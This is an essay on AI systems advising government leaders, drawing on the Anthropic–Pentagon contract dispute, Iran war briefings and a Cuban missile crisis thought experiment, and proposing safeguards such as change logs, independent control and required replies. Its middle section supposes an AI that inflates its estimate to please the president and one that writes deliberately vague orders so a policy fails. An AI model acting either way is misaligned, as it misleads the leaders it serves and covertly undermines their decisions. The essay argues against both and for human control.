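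Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how much pressure a government can put on an AI supplier. According to *Garbage In, Carnage Out*, an opinion article in *The Nation* (Futrelle, 2026), officials removed contract language that barred the use of Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. Anthropic refused the change and lost a $200 million contract, and Hegseth called the company a supply chain risk. The dispute was about how the Pentagon could use Claude, and there is no public sign that officials asked for a more agreeable adviser. But a supplier that received such a request would know that refusing it might bring similar penalties.

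People usually notice when an official silences a human adviser. In 2025 Gabbard dismissed the acting head of the National Intelligence Council after the release of a memo that contradicted the administration's case for deporting Venezuelans, and the press reported it. Kent could announce his resignation and give his reasons. But an official could silence an AI by editing one sentence in its instructions, and the people who read its advice might not notice for months.

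| Way to silence an AI adviser | Who could do it | What would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Rewrite its instructions, for example to support approved policy | The office that runs it | A log of every version, open to an outside inspector |
| Withhold the reports that would lead it to object | The agencies that own them | A list of the documents it received for each question |
| Replace or retrain the model | The buyer or the developer | A fixed set of flawed plans for it to assess before and after the change |
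| Keep its objections from the leader | The leader's staff | Numbered objections, with a record of who received each one |

### Obeying without endorsing

Officials may want to edit the instructions because they see continued objections as disloyalty, but an adviser can obey a decision without endorsing it. Suppose in October 1962 an AI tells Kennedy that a blockade alone has a 40 per cent chance of making Khrushchev remove the missiles, and recommends also offering to withdraw the Jupiters. Kennedy decides on the blockade alone. The AI should then help the staff draft clear and complete orders for it. If someone asks the next morning how likely the blockade is to work, the AI should still say 40 per cent unless new evidence has come in.

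Kennedy's choice is not evidence about Khrushchev, so an AI that raised its estimate to 80 per cent because the president had decided would be giving him false information. An AI that wrote vague orders in the hope that the blockade would fail would be disobeying him while appearing to help, which is worse than an open refusal. However, the president may know something that the AI does not, such as the contents of a private message from Moscow. In that case, the AI should ask what he knows and change its estimate only because of that information.

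Honest estimates matter even more after a decision, because the leader needs to know when to change course. Just Security reports that Pentagon briefings during the Iran war emphasised each day's successes, while leaked assessments showed that Iran kept its nuclear material and could still attack with missiles and drones. An AI instructed to support the policy would have produced more of the same optimistic briefings. An AI instructed to carry out the policy but keep its estimates separate could have helped plan the next day's strikes while reporting that the previous day's strikes had not reopened the strait.

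### A sceptic by design

*The Case for Engineering an AI Partner for Intellectual Honesty* (Small Wars Journal, 2026), by two retired US Army officers who work at the Army's staff college, proposes an AI "Chief Skeptic". It would use the analysis of competing hypotheses, a method Richards Heuer developed at the CIA. Analysts list several explanations and check each piece of evidence against all of them, looking mainly for contradictions. The AI would also reject vague words such as "likely" and ask for a probability instead.

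Netanyahu's plan shows how the method works. One hypothesis is that bombing would bring down Iran's government, and another is that the government would survive and replace its dead leader. New street protests would fit both, so a prediction of protests should hardly change anyone's mind. A united opposition ready to take power would fit the first much better, and the National Intelligence Council found that none existed. An AI could make this comparison in minutes and show the president which of the arguments he had heard did little to distinguish between the hypotheses.

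The proposal overstates what this would achieve. It claims that the Chief Skeptic would have "systematically dismantled" the case that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction, and that asking for a number would have made the fatal launch of the space shuttle Challenger nearly indefensible. But a leader who wants to go ahead can dispute the number, and in February 2026 a clear judgement reportedly did not deter Trump. The article also leaves out who would control the system, so the people whose plans it criticised might be able to switch it off.

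### Separate control, a record and a reply

A government could give the AI that criticizes its plans to an office that does not write them. White House staff could run it, but they serve the president and may want to spare him trouble. Just Security proposes an analytic review board independent of the director of national intelligence. Such a board could control the AI's instructions, so that any change would need its agreement, while the White House would still decide when to use the system. The board could then obstruct a policy by instructing the AI to find fault with it, so the log of changes would have to include the board's own.

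A written record would cost less and might be more useful. For each major decision, staff would save the question put to the AI, the list of documents it was given, the model version, its full answer and the time. This record would have settled much of the argument about Iran. Senators would not have had to ask Gabbard three times what the president knew, or de Waal to guess what an AI would have said. Just Security proposes that Congress receive a comparable record of what the agencies believed before any use of force, including their dissents and the gaps in their information. The same record should hold both human and AI objections, so that the AI's do not crowd out the others.

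A required reply is the most demanding of these safeguards. If any reply counts, officials will write that the military can handle any problems, so they should have to explain what they would do if the objection proved right. For the Strait of Hormuz, a useful reply would have named the ships available to reopen it, the time they would need, and the oil price the government was prepared to accept in the meantime. If nobody could write that reply, the president would have learned before the war that the government had not worked out how to handle a closure. To keep the AI from overwhelming officials with warnings, the rule could cover only three objections, which a senior official would select and sign.

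The need for secrecy is a serious argument against all this. The organisers kept the February meetings small to prevent leaks, and a document listing the weaknesses of a war plan would be very useful to the enemy. Leaders who fear disclosure may also stop asking difficult questions in writing. The staff could seal the record and give copies only to the congressional intelligence committees, and only after the operation has started. This would reduce the danger but not remove it, and some leaders would still prefer to talk off the record.

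Requiring leaders to answer an AI's dissent in writing would cause some delay, but governments often have time for it. Trump had 17 days between Netanyahu's presentation and the first strikes, and Kennedy had nearly two weeks after the decisive meeting on the Bay of Pigs. Nixon's advisers had only about an hour in October 1973, and having to answer an AI first could have been dangerous. The rule would need an exception for such cases, with the reply due within a day or two. Governments that have time to reply might still use the exception for convenience, so the record should also state who invoked it and why.

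Democratic authority limits what any of these rules should do, because voters chose the president, not the AI or the company that trained it. Just Security accepts that Congress cannot force a president to heed a warning and should not try. The duty to reply should therefore fall on officials, and the AI should have no power to stop or delay an order. The president should also be free to stop using the AI, since a system that its users could not remove would be more dangerous than one that flattered them. If he removes it, the record should show when he did so and which objections were still unanswered.
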